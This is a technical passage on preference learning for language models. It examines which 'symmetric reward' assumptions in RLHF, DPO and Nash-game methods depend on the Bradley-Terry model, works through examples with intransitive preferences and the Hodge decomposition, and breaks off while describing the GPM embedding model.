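# Symmetric reward assumptions in preference learning, with and without the Bradley-Terry model

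## Preference data, reward models and four meanings of symmetry

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparisons. Somebody picks the better of two responses to the same request, and a training method uses many such choices to change the system's behaviour. Developers of language models use it for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tone or clarity. Most of the methods treat the two responses symmetrically in some way: one function scores both, or the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, or a single model plays both sides of a contest. The usual justification is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every response a score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two scores. Real preferences may not fit that model, so it matters which of these practices depend on it.

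### Comparisons and preference probability

Each record in a comparison dataset contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on these methods, that this format is used because people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Rating interfaces vary. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models) let visitors declare a tie, and some products ask only for a thumb up or down. Almost everyone then reduces the data to a winner and a loser for training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers often break rankings of longer lists into pairs.

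The discussion below uses one pair of responses to a prompt that asks for the capital of France. Response y names Paris and adds a detail about the city, and response y' is the single word "Paris". Raters disagree about which is better, and the preference probability P(y ≻ y'), the chance that a rater prefers y to y' for this prompt, is 0.8. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of rater as the source of randomness, so a person picked at random chooses y with probability 0.8.

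A preference dataset contains single outcomes, each of which goes to y with probability 0.8, but not the probability itself. If the pair has three labels, the chance that all three go to y is 51%, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the same 0.8 to warn that a small sample can make a contested preference look unanimous. Here y and y' denote the two responses regardless of which wins, while y⁺ and y⁻ denote the preferred and rejected responses, so y is the rejected response in a fifth of the labels.

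### From comparisons to a trained model

A policy π is the model being trained, and π(y) is the probability that it gives response y. The formulas omit the prompt, which is the same throughout. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and one response and returns one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, describes the usual way to build one, which is to attach a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state so that it outputs a score r(y) instead of the next word.

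To fit the reward model, developers run both responses of a labelled pair through it and subtract the scores. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference into a probability, and training makes the rater's actual choice as probable as possible by minimising

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the predicted probabilities, so the scores are not absolute measurements.

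Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, divide the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations of good answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons, and finally let the policy write responses while a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective in the last stage is to maximise

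E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model from the first stage. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that the policy produces; it is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, the policy would be free to exploit whatever errors the reward model contains.

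This regularised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives y and y' equal probability, the optimal policy prefers y at odds of exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β) to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation runs the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The term with Z would be hopeless to compute for a language model, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),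 and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ).

Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO fits a reward model and stores it as a policy, and that the common belief that it trains a policy instead of a reward model is a misunderstanding. Storing the reward model this way works only because the loss depends on a difference of rewards.

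### Four assumptions under one name

"Symmetric reward" has no settled meaning in the research literature. The term could refer to at least four assumptions: one about the raters' preferences, one about the model of those preferences, one about the training signal, and one about a game between two policies.

Meaning 1 is complementarity: P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. If 80% of raters choose the fuller answer about Paris, 20% choose the bare one. This definition does not involve scores. Equivalently, P − 1/2 changes sign when the two responses are swapped, from +0.3 to −0.3 in the example; a function with this property is antisymmetric. A forced choice between two responses satisfies complementarity as long as their order on the screen doesn't affect the choice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this property by entering every label twice, as a 1 for the winner against the loser and as a 0 for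 the loser against the winner, which reduces the variance of their training loss.

Meaning 2 is a shared score with a symmetric link. It requires that

P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')), with F(t) + F(−t) = 1.

The same function r scores both responses, and the preference probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The link function F converts that difference into a probability. If a lead of x gives probability p, a deficit of x gives 1 − p. The Bradley-Terry model is the case in which F is the logistic function. Under it, a preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 101.39 and 100. The gap depends on F as well as on the raters. If F is the cumulative normal distribution, the same 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 0.84. Each choice of F reflects a different assumption about the noise in people's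 judgments and leads to a different training objective, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the general form of most pairwise methods as a loss applied to the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Meaning 2 also makes a more demanding assumption, that r(y) stays the same whichever response y is compared with. A single pair cannot test this, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 matches some gap in scores. With three responses the assumption can be tested, because two of the gaps determine the third.

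Meaning 3 is equal and opposite targets. The training method assigns +c to the preferred response and −c to the rejected one, with the same c for every label. In a hundred comparisons of the example pair, y receives +c eighty times and −c twenty times, an average of +0.6c, and y' averages −0.6c. The 80 to 20 split shows up only in the averages, because each individual target is the same size as it would be if the preference were unanimous.

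DPO contains something close to this. In Lambert's derivation of its gradient, each step pushes log π(y⁺) up and log π(y⁻) down with equal weight, β times σ(implicit reward of y⁻ minus implicit reward of y⁺). This weight starts at β/2, when the policy still equals the reference policy, and changes during training. Once the implicit reward of y exceeds that of y' by 1.39, a label for y carries a weight of 0.2β and a label for y' carries 0.8β, so 80 labels for y and 20 for y' cancel out. Constant rewards of +c and −c have no such balance point. The average reward for y stays at 0.6c, so training keeps favouring y until something else, such as the KL penalty, holds it back.

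Pushing the preferred and rejected responses equally hard does not guarantee that their probabilities change by equal amounts. Lambert describes how DPO can lower the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. A method can also treat the two sides unequally on purpose. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation learns from single responses marked good or bad. Raheja and Pochhi describe its loss functions as asymmetric, to reflect the human tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

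Meaning 4 is a symmetric two-player game. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes both responses as input and outputs P(y ≻ y'). Two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the other's, and the second player's payoff is one minus that. If the first player answers with y and the second with y', the payoffs are 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the answers swaps the payoffs, and if both players answer with y, each gets 0.5. If only these two responses are available, y is the better choice whichever one the opponent gives, so without regularisation both players give y at equilibrium. More generally, the aim is a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

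Because the game is the same for both players, Munos and colleagues need to track the training of only one, and a policy can serve as its own opponent. Their training signal is P − 1/2, minus a penalty for drift from the reference policy. If y is preferred to y' with probability 0.8, then before the penalty y receives +0.3 and y' would receive −0.3.

These numbers lead to very different policies, even though both methods treat the two responses symmetrically and start from the same preference probability of 0.8. Suppose the reference policy gives y and y' equal probability and the KL penalty has strength 0.1. The game's regularised equilibrium then favours y at odds of exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20 to 1. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model favours y at odds of exp(1.39/0.1), or about a million to one.

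### What the literature calls symmetric

The terminology does little to distinguish these assumptions. Munos and colleagues call the preference model "antisymmetric" to mean complementarity, although strictly P − 1/2 is antisymmetric, not P. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), an analysis of a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the word in the same way, then refers in the next sentence to the "symmetric Nash equilibrium" of a two-player game. The two terms sound like opposites, but they refer to meanings 1 and 4.

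Other papers use the word in senses outside these four. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) calls a loss function symmetric if its values at margins t and −t add up to a constant. The logistic loss is non-symmetric by this definition, even though it is used to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose link is symmetric. The paper also applies the word to label noise that flips labels at random at a given rate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies graded judgments such as "slightly better" and "much better", and calls a model symmetric if each grade in favour of y mirrors the same grade in favour of y'. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses "symmetrization" for averaging the rewards that a response gets under two paired prompts, which is unrelated to winners and losers.

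A claim that symmetric rewards do or do not depend on the Bradley-Terry model is therefore ambiguous until the symmetry is specified. It also helps to distinguish the preferences from the model of them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) first defines the preference probabilities that the data reflect, then introduces Bradley-Terry as an assumption that those probabilities may or may not satisfy. A general preference model assumes only complementarity, so it allows even cycles, where raters usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For each of the four meanings, the question is whether it requires the Bradley-Terry model, needs only complementarity, or depends on something else, such as how the loss is designed.

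## How the Bradley-Terry model justifies symmetric rewards

The Bradley-Terry model combines a shared score with a symmetric link, which is meaning 2 above. The usual derivations of equal and opposite updates and of the DPO loss start from this model, but many of their results hold under weaker assumptions. Building the model from its assumptions is the easiest way to see which ones each result uses.

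### A noisy rater

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two items perceives the strength of each with some error and picks whichever seems stronger. For two responses, the perceived values are

u = r(y) + ε and u' = r(y') + ε',

where r(y) and r(y') are fixed scores and ε and ε' are independent random errors. The rater picks y if u is larger than u'. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model follows if they have a Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell curve under which an error stays below t with probability exp(−e⁻ᵗ).

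Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the calculation. Write a for exp(r(y)) and a' for exp(r(y')). If the rater perceives y at the value u, then y' falls below it with probability exp(−a'e⁻ᵘ). The density of u is a e⁻ᵘ exp(−a e⁻ᵘ). Multiplying the two and integrating over every possible u, with the substitution s = e⁻ᵘ, gives

P(y ≻ y') = ∫₀^∞ a exp(−(a + a')s) ds = a / (a + a').

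Dividing top and bottom by a turns this into σ(r(y) − r(y')).

One argument for the Gumbel distribution is psychological. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Thompson and Singh argued in 1967 that an impression comes from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the errors are roughly normal and the result is Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, of which the Gumbel is the best known, and the result is Bradley-Terry. But the logistic form is usually preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024).

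### What the derivation assumes about annotators

Sun and colleagues also spell out the model's assumptions about annotators, which earlier work on RLHF had left unstated. Every response has a true score that is the same for everyone. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and always picks the response with the higher total, so the only randomness is in which annotator is assigned. For every pair of responses, the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution.

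That last assumption is consistent, because independent Gumbel biases with a common scale satisfy it. With three responses, the bias difference between the first and the third is the sum of the other two differences. A sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic, but these two differences both contain the second response's bias, so they are not independent and their sum can be logistic.

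Under these assumptions, each annotator consistently ranks all the responses by score plus bias. The 20% who prefer the bare "Paris" have biases that outweigh a score gap of 1.39. The formula is the same if one annotator's judgment varies from occasion to occasion, so we cannot tell from a good fit where the randomness comes from.

Independence is a strong requirement. Suppose two drafts of an answer are identical except for a typo in one, and a third answer is unrelated. A rater who dislikes the drafts' approach dislikes both, so the errors for the two drafts are largely shared. If 52% of raters prefer the clean draft to the third answer and 48% prefer the flawed draft to it, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 54% prefer the clean draft to the flawed one, but almost everyone who notices the typo would prefer the clean draft.

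Unequal noise causes worse trouble. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate it with four dice:

- A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0.
- B has a 3 on every face.
- C has 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2.
- D has 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1.

Die A beats die B two times in three, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A at the same rate. The rolls are independent, but the noise differs from die to die, and A beats B despite having the lower average (2.67 against 3). No single score per die can reproduce this cycle through score differences.

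### Why the link function is symmetric

The rater picks y when ε' − ε is smaller than r(y) − r(y'). If ε' − ε has the same distribution for every pair, the link function F is therefore its distribution function, whatever the noise. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) calls models of this form Fechnerian.

If the two errors are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging them changes nothing, so ε' − ε and ε − ε' have the same distribution. Leaving exact ties aside,

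F(−t) = P(ε' − ε < −t) = P(ε − ε' > t) = P(ε' − ε > t) = 1 − F(t).

The difference between two independent, identically distributed errors is symmetric around zero, so its distribution function F satisfies F(t) + F(−t) = 1. This holds even when the errors themselves are skewed, as Gumbel errors are, with their longer right tail. Makhijani and Ugander use the same fact to prove that in any model with independent, identically distributed noise, including Thurstone's, the response with the higher score wins more than half the time, which rules out cycles.

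A shorter argument for symmetry does not assume noise. Suppose that P(y ≻ y') equals F(r(y) − r(y')) for some function F. Complementarity means that the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one, so F(t) + F(−t) = 1 at every score gap t that occurs. The link's symmetry therefore follows from complementarity and the existence of a shared score, which is the more demanding assumption.

Bradley-Terry's logistic link is hard to distinguish from Thurstone's normal link using preference data. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.8. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so raters prefer A to C at odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to one, or 94.1% of the time. Under Thurstone's model, the two reward gaps of 0.84 add up, which gives 95.4%. Even with the first two probabilities known exactly, telling these predictions apart would take more than a thousand labels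 comparing A with C. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

### Equal and opposite gradients

Fitting a reward model means changing the scores to lower the loss −log σ(m), where m = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) is the margin. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m), so

∂loss/∂r(y⁺) = −σ(−m) and ∂loss/∂r(y⁻) = +σ(−m).

Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so it raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected response's score with the same weight, σ(−m). DPO's gradient multiplies this weight by β.

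When the same pair is labeled many times, the forces partly cancel. If raters prefer y with probability p and the model predicts q, the average force on the score of y is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, and the average force on the score of y' is q − p. Both are zero when q = p. If the preferences contain a cycle, no set of scores matches every pair, so the fitted scores trade off errors across pairs.

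This symmetry does not come from the logistic function. If we replace −log σ(m) with any differentiable function f(m), the chain rule gives a derivative of f'(m) with respect to the preferred response's score and −f'(m) with respect to the other score. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) collects six such losses from the older literature on classification. Four of them produce the following forces on the preferred and rejected scores.

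| Loss | Forces at m = 0 | Forces at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.12 and −0.12 |
| Squared, (m − 1)² | +2 and −2 | −2 and +2 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Exponential, e⁻ᵐ | +1 and −1 | +0.14 and −0.14 |

The losses differ in when they stop pushing the two scores apart, and the squared loss pulls them back together once the margin exceeds 1. In every row, however, the gradients with respect to the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign.

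Tang and colleagues make no assumption about the raters' preferences. They attribute the difference form to the goal of RLHF, because maximising a reward assumes that one number describes each response. This is fair, but it mostly moves the assumption from the preferences to the goal. Tang and colleagues accept that maximising a reward is an imperfect formulation when the responses have no overall order.

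A loss that depends on more than the margin between the two scores may not push them equally in opposite directions. For example, an ordinary classifier can be trained to recognise winners and losers one response at a time, with the loss −log σ(r(y⁺)) − log σ(−r(y⁻)). When the winner's score is 2 and the loser's is 0, this loss pushes the winner's score up with a force of 0.12 and the loser's down with a force of 0.5. Sun and colleagues propose classification as an alternative to Bradley-Terry, arguing that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly.

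Even when the loss's gradients with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, the scores need not change by equal amounts, because the same network computes both. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two scores with respect to the network's weights. While the loss is still pushing the scores apart, a small gradient step changes r(y⁺) in proportion to |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻, and r(y⁻) in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|². The margin cannot shrink, since its change is proportional to |g⁺ − g⁻|², but both scores may rise or both may fall.

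### Where zero lies is a convention

The gradients of a loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite exactly when adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. A loss that depends only on the margin is unchanged by such a shift, so its two derivatives add up to zero. Conversely, if the derivatives always add up to zero, the loss depends only on the margin.

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if c differs between prompts. Each factor exp(r(y)/β) in the policy is multiplied by exp(c/β), but so is the normalising constant Z, so the multipliers cancel. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by such a constant, and show that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

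Choosing c gives the scores definite values. Two common choices are to make the scores sum to zero or to give one chosen item a score of zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). According to Rafailov and colleagues, earlier RLHF work centred the rewards for each prompt at zero to reduce their variance. Centring can make training steadier, but it adds no information about the responses. A negative centred score means that a response is below average for its prompt, but the response may still be excellent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats this as a weakness, since developers cannot set a threshold for acceptable quality on a purely relative scale. The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the preference data to address this.

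### Three responses break the equal and opposite pattern

Centring a single pair gives scores that look like meaning 3. For the two answers about Paris, 1.39 and 0 become 0.69 and −0.69. It is tempting to conclude that the Bradley-Terry model assigns the winner and the loser equal and opposite rewards, but this fails with a third response. Require r(winner) = −r(loser) for every pair among A, B and C. Whoever wins, the requirement amounts to

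r(A) = −r(B), r(B) = −r(C) and r(A) = −r(C).

The first two equations give r(A) = r(C). Together with the third, this means r(A) = −r(A), so r(A), r(B) and r(C) are all zero. The model then predicts that each item in any pair has a 50% chance of being preferred.

Equal and opposite rewards therefore belong to a pair of responses, not to each response alone. In the chain where A beats B and B beats C at 80% each, the centred Bradley-Terry scores are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Splitting each score gap equally between the two responses gives rewards of ±0.69 for A against B and for B against C, and ±1.39 for A against C. B receives −0.69 against A and +0.69 against C, although its score is 0. Fixed targets such as ±0.5 are even less like scores, because they depend only on which response won.

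The conflict tends not to show up in preference datasets because, as Sun and colleagues observe, each response is typically compared only once, and centring works for any single pair. The conflict appears once raters compare three responses to the same prompt with one another.

### The same cancellation in DPO

DPO depends on the freedom to shift rewards by a constant. Its derivation relies on π* being the best policy under the regularised objective. Rewriting that objective in terms of π* shows why it is:

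E[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π* itself.

The reward and the implicit reward differ by β log Z, which depends only on the prompt, so this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The subtraction happens before the logistic function is applied, so other losses on the margin also become losses on the policy. Tang and colleagues apply several loss functions to the difference in implicit rewards. The squared loss gives the IPO method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and the hinge loss gives the main part of the SLiC method. For any such loss, the best policy is the one that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted with the same loss.

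Implicit rewards do not have to be centred on zero. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives each Paris answer a probability of 0.5. The policy that matches the raters gives the two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so their implicit rewards are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. These differ by 1.39, as the model requires, but they are not equal and opposite.

When the model can also give responses that were not compared, the comparisons do not determine even that constant. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss stays the same if the probabilities of all the compared responses shrink by a common factor and the freed probability goes to responses outside the data. For example, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 for two compared responses give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.2. The common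 factor adds another constant shift to the implicit rewards of the compared responses.

Kim and colleagues also derive the DPO counterpart of the force p − q. In one small training step, a response's implicit reward changes in proportion to its true win rate against the responses it is compared with in the data, minus the win rate that the policy implies. When they trained on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as predicted. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more probable. When they trained on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less probable, which they attribute partly to updates for one response affecting others with similar meanings.

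Rafailov and colleagues report that a language model's output can degenerate if every pair's update has the same constant weight instead of a shrinking one.

### What is special to Bradley-Terry

Models of the form P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')), with an increasing and symmetric F, have these features in common:

- The scores have no natural zero, so centring is a convention.
- Fitting by a loss on the score difference gives the two scores equal and opposite gradients.
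- The prompt-dependent constant cancels when a policy's implicit rewards replace the scores.
- If raters prefer A to B and B to C at least half the time, they prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity.

What the logistic link adds concerns how comparisons combine. Hamilton and colleagues show that each of the following leads to the Bradley-Terry model:

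- Odds multiply along a chain. Equivalently, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as probable as its reverse.
- For a given set of comparisons, the number of wins of each response contains everything the data reveal about the scores. Reversing three results that form a cycle leaves the estimates as they were.
- When raters choose from a longer list, the odds between two responses do not depend on which others are on it. This is Luce's choice axiom.
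- Among all sets of preference probabilities under which each response's expected wins equal its observed wins, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy, which roughly means that they add the fewest assumptions.

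## Preference models more general than Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry is the strictest in a series of preference models, each of which allows every pattern of preferences that the stricter ones allow, and more. In the order given by *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), score-difference models, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which implies a moderate version, which implies a weak one. The most general model has no transitivity condition. Models more general than the score-difference class don't require shared scores, but even the most general model can keep complementarity.

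### From score differences to arbitrary preferences

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7. The models differ in which probabilities they allow for preferring A to C.

| Model | Condition | What it allows for P(A ≻ C) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')) | exactly 0.903 |
| Any symmetric link | P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')), with F increasing and F(t) + F(−t) = 1 | above 0.8; the value depends on F |
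| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(A ≻ C) ≥ max{P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C)} | 0.8 or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | P(A ≻ C) ≥ min{P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C)} | 0.7 or more |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(A ≻ C) ≥ 1/2 | 0.5 or more |
| Any complementary P | P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The transitivity conditions follow *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026). They apply to any three responses A, B and C for which P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least 1/2. Thurstone's normal link, which belongs in the second row, gives 0.914.

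The second and third rows look almost the same with three responses but differ more as responses are added. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that score-difference models make up a relatively small part of what strong stochastic transitivity allows. Noisy sorting, which *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) describes, is a simple model that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but is not a score-difference model with a strictly increasing link. The responses have a fixed ranking, and the higher-ranked one wins with the same probability, say 0.7, whether the two are neighbours or far apart. If A ranks above B and B above C, a score-difference model makes A's lead over C the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so a strictly increasing link would give A more than a 0.7 chance of beating C.

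A link with a flat stretch would get around that example. It would not help with these four responses:

- P(A ≻ B) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ D) = 0.6
- P(A ≻ C) = 0.75 and P(B ≻ D) = 0.8
- P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 and P(A ≻ D) = 0.85

Every trio satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If scores determined these preferences, the first line would mean that A leads B by more than C leads D. Adding B's lead over C to both sides would then show that A leads C by more than B leads D. But raters prefer B to D more often than they prefer A to C, so no scores fit, whatever the link function.

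According to Okahara and colleagues, weak stochastic transitivity is the weakest condition under which all the majority preferences agree with one overall ranking, with ties allowed. Scores can then reproduce which response the majority prefers in each pair, but not how large that majority is.

Of the four symmetries, complementarity (meaning 1) holds in every row of the table. The symmetric link guarantees it in the first two rows, and in the others it is a separate assumption. A shared score with a symmetric link (meaning 2) defines the second row and can fail from the third row on. The symmetric game (meaning 4) needs only payoffs of P and 1 − P, so complementarity is enough to set it up. Equal and opposite targets (meaning 3) are a choice about how to turn a label into a training signal, and no row requires them or rules them out.

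### Why no scores can reproduce a cycle

The last row of the table allows P(A ≻ C) to be 0.4, which means that 60% of raters prefer C to A. This gives the example used from here on:

P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6.

No scores with an increasing, symmetric link F can reproduce these numbers. Symmetry gives F(0) = 1/2, so a response wins more than half the time only if its score is higher. The three probabilities would therefore require r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because the first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C).

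The argument doesn't depend on the shape of F, so replacing the logistic function with another link doesn't help. Using a separate link for each pair doesn't help either, as long as the option with the higher score wins most of the time. With any three distinct scores, the model mispredicts at least one of the three majority preferences.

Under Bradley-Terry, a cycle and its reverse are equally probable, so the ratio of their probabilities measures how far the model fails. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6. If three raters each judge a different pair independently, they produce this cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 and its reverse with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, so the first is 14 times as likely.

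### Splitting preferences into scores and a cycle

Although the three responses form a cycle, A does better overall than the other two because it beats B by a wide margin and loses to C by a narrow one. The Hodge decomposition separates this overall advantage from the cycle, and *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applies it to rankings.

It starts by subtracting 1/2 from each probability, which gives a table of margins. A positive margin means that the response on the left wins more than half the time.

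| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.067 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.033 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.033 |

The table is antisymmetric, and the averages in its last column are the scores. The differences between these scores form the score part of the table. A's score is 0.1 higher than those of B and C, which are equal.

Subtracting the score part from the margins leaves

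- A against B: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- B against C: 0.2 − 0 = 0.2
- C against A: 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.

In this cyclic part, each response beats the next by 0.2 and loses to the one before it by 0.2, so every response has an average margin of zero.

For three responses, we can find the cyclic part by adding the margins around the loop, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Score differences cancel around a loop, since (s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0, so the whole 0.6 comes from the cyclic part. The 2008 paper calls this sum the curl. If raters have compared every pair and the curl is zero for every trio, the margins are score differences.

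When every pair has a margin, the split is unique and its two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the margins. In the example, the squared margins sum to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, with 0.02 from the score part and 0.12 from the cyclic part, so about 86% of the variation is cyclic.

The score part and the cyclic part are both antisymmetric. Swapping A and B changes A's score lead from +0.1 to −0.1 and the cyclic margin from +0.2 to −0.2. Antisymmetry therefore holds even when scores cannot explain the preferences, so a model can drop the assumption of scores and keep complementarity. Score differences are a small part of what antisymmetry allows. Ten responses have 45 independent margins, and scores account for only 9 of those 45 dimensions, while the other 36 are cyclic.

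Such a split is harder to interpret when comparisons are missing. If raters compare only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, then no three items have all been compared with each other, so checking trios cannot reveal a cycle of all four. The 2008 paper puts such cycles in a third part, called harmonic, which is zero when every pair has been compared.

The result also depends on the scale. In the earlier Bradley-Terry chain, A beats B and B beats C at 80% each, and A beats C at 94.1%. The margins around the loop add up to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.441 = 0.159, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.053 on each edge even though there is no cycle. So a cyclic part in P − 1/2 shows only that the probabilities are not linear in the scores. It is not evidence of a cycle, or even against Bradley-Terry.

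Okahara and colleagues apply the decomposition to a match-up value, which in their model is the log-odds log(P/(1 − P)). On this scale, the cyclic part is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. In the running example, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. They split into scores of 0.33, −0.18 and −0.15 for A, B and C, and a cyclic part of 0.88 on each edge. C now scores slightly higher than B, although the two had equal scores on the probability scale. The ranking of two responses by score may therefore depend on the choice of scale, which has nothing to do with the raters.

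### How GPM represents cycles

The margins above need a separate entry for every pair of responses, so they can't cover the new responses a language model keeps producing. A learned model has to predict the preference from the text. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), which does this without giving each response a single score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to earlier work in decision theory that generalised utility to allow cyclic preferences.

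GPM handles a pair in the following steps.

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response. An added output layer turns its final hidden state into a vector of 2k numbers, scaled to length 1. This vector is the response's embedding.
2. The 2k numbers form k pairs, so the response has a point (a, b) in each of k planes.
3. For a second response with the point (a', b') in the same plane, the model computes ab' − ba'.
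4. A separate layer, which reads only the prompt, gives each plane a non-negative weight λ. The preference score s(y, y') is the weighted sum over the planes:

   s(y, y') = Σ λ (ab' − ba').

5. The logistic function converts the score into a probability, P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y, y')).

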